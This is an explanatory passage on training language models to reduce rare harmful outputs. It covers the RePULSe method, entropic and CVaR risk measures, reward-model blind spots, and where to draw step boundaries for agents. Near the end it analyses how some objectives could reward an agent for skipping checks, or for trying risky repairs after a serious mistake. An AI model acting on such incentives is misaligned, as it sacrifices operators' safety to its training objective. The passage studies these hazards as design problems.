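All the RLHF methods above learn from responses that the current model produces. As training succeeds, bad responses become rarer and the model receives fewer direct corrections. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a one-in-a-million failure matters when a model answers billions of queries. A billion queries would produce about a thousand such failures.

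Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find the bad responses. Its target is the distribution

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\propto \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\,\ell(x,y)},$$

which favours responses that are both costly and reasonably likely under the current model. Each update has three stages:

1. The second model generates responses and learns to match the target more closely.
2. The algorithm weights these responses to correct for the remaining mismatch, then lowers their probability under the main model.
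3. The main model generates its own responses and trains on them in the usual way, which maintains its average score.

The added term has a simple interpretation. Let φ be the main model's parameters. Differentiating the entropic risk measure for one prompt gives

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(\ell)=\frac1\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Lowering the log-probability of samples from σ is therefore the same as reducing the entropic risk of the response. Apart from sampling error, RePULSe minimises the average loss plus a multiple of that risk. The entropic measure has the same value whether one applies it to the whole response or token by token, so this objective does not depend on what counts as a step.

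Sampling from σ can be far more efficient than waiting for failures. At θ = 1, a one-in-a-million response whose loss is 20 higher than every other response's has a probability of 99.8% under σ. But the second model still has to find that response before it can learn to produce it often. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be harder when the original model is already well trained, because such a model produces few bad examples to learn from.

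The first test of RePULSe used a small model, DistilGPT2, which added two tokens to the prompt "This man is a". Two tokens are few enough to calculate the total probability that the output contains a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

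Larger tests used 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial. Zhao and colleagues gave each method the same number of sampled responses, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model.

| | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward below which a response counts as bad | −5 | −7 |
| Test responses for each trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
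| Training runs for each setting | 10 | 5 |

In both tests, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the average return, which includes the drift penalty, and the proportion of bad responses. For SmolLM, the advantage appeared where bad responses were least common. RePULSe also seemed to resist an automated attack that adds a misleading suffix to the prompt, but this evidence is weaker because the attack was tested on only ten prompts and counted as a success if any of 1000 replies was bad.

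The improvement depended on training almost to completion. With a weaker drift penalty, the models had more left to learn, and RePULSe fell well behind standard methods that had made twice as many updates. The evaluations also could not verify a one-in-a-million failure rate, because such a failure has a 5% chance of appearing in 50,000 responses.

In one variant that failed, Zhao and colleagues applied an ordinary reinforcement-learning update to the bad samples, with the samples' own average as the baseline. The update raised the probability of responses that were bad but not the worst, and the model soon learned to produce them. The CVaR gradient avoids this because it measures every loss in the tail from the threshold, so it never directly encourages a response in the tail.

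### Harm that the reward model misses

Every method that relies on a reward model can reduce only the failures that receive a bad score. If the reward model scores subtly dangerous medical advice as an ordinary answer, that advice is not in the measured tail, and a smaller α will not add it. RePULSe's second model misses such failures too, because it searches for responses with low scores.

Suppose one response in 10,000 is severe. The reward model gives a very bad score to 90% of these, and mistakenly to one in 1,000 harmless responses. Only about 8% of the responses with very bad scores are then severe. An objective that concentrates on these scores therefore trains mostly on the reward model's mistakes, and the share of mistakes grows as training removes the real failures. If training eventually removes every response with a very bad score, the measured CVaR will look excellent, but the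 severe responses that the reward model missed will remain, at a rate of one in 100,000, or 10,000 in a billion.

A good score does not guarantee a good response either. In an example from Chaudhary and colleagues, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues with praise for the acting and the story. The resulting review has a high sentiment score but contradicts itself. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found nonsensical or irrelevant responses that scored poorly without being dangerous. They set strict thresholds after reading examples, and accept that these thresholds miss some undesirable outputs.

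Liu and colleagues consider scoring by reward models a limitation of their tests. They propose that people score several responses to each prompt and average the worst ones. This would be a good check on common failures, but to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs in one response in 100,000, people would have to read about 300,000 randomly sampled responses. A second scorer built from different data could help them choose which responses to read by showing where the two scorers disagree, but only if the scorers did not make the same mistakes.

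### Agents and the length of a step

When a model calls a tool or talks with a person, the reply adds randomness from outside the model, so the model's message no longer determines the next state. A nested risk measure can therefore account for the uncertainty that remains after the model has chosen its message.

The designer has to decide whether a token, a message or an exchange is one step. Consider an agent that has a 0.01 probability of sending a destructive command in a given turn. Half the time no backup exists, and the command then causes a loss of $L$. The mean loss is 0.005 L. At α = 0.1, the risk depends on how the designer divides the turn:

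| What the risk measure acts on | Value |
|---|---|
| The tool's reply only, averaged over the model's messages | 0.01 L |
| The message and the reply together, as one draw | 0.05 L |
| The message and the reply, as two draws | 0.1 L |
| Each of three equally unlikely tokens in the command, then the reply | L |

Counting tokens separately is hard to justify. The value rises to $L$ because the adversary can raise each token's probability from about 0.22 to 1. If the software represented the same command as a single token, the value would fall to $0.1L$. Averaging over the model's messages has the opposite fault of understating the danger of a rare command in a system that will keep sampling at random.

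An exchange, from one outside reply to the next, is a better unit. It includes the model's sampling and gives each reply its own allowance for error. This allowance makes sense if the training environment simulates tools and users, because the simulator may underestimate how often a tool fails or a web page is misleading. It makes less sense if the environment runs the same software as the finished system.

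Exchanges still have the same weakness as the switchable ice sensor if the agent controls when they end. Suppose a database change causes a loss of $L$ only if two things go wrong, each with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the nested value is $L$ if the agent makes the change in two calls and reads the result of the first, but $0.1L$ if it puts both operations into one script. Unless seeing the first result lets the agent easily repair the problem, the objective rewards it for not checking. Fixed checkpoints in the environment would prevent this if the agent could not merge them.

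End-of-episode CVaR gives no such incentive, and an agent's transcript often contains the past losses that its policy needs as input. But once a serious mistake has put a run in the tail, an agent trained on end-of-episode CVaR may try a risky repair, just as the car took the narrow road.

The nested alternative requires either restarting the environment many times from saved points or training a critic that learns from single replies. Saved points are practical for files and software, which a designer can copy exactly, but much less practical for conversations with real people. The experiments with single responses therefore do not show whether a tail measure at each exchange prevents severe failures more often than one applied to the complete run, which is the most important question for agents.
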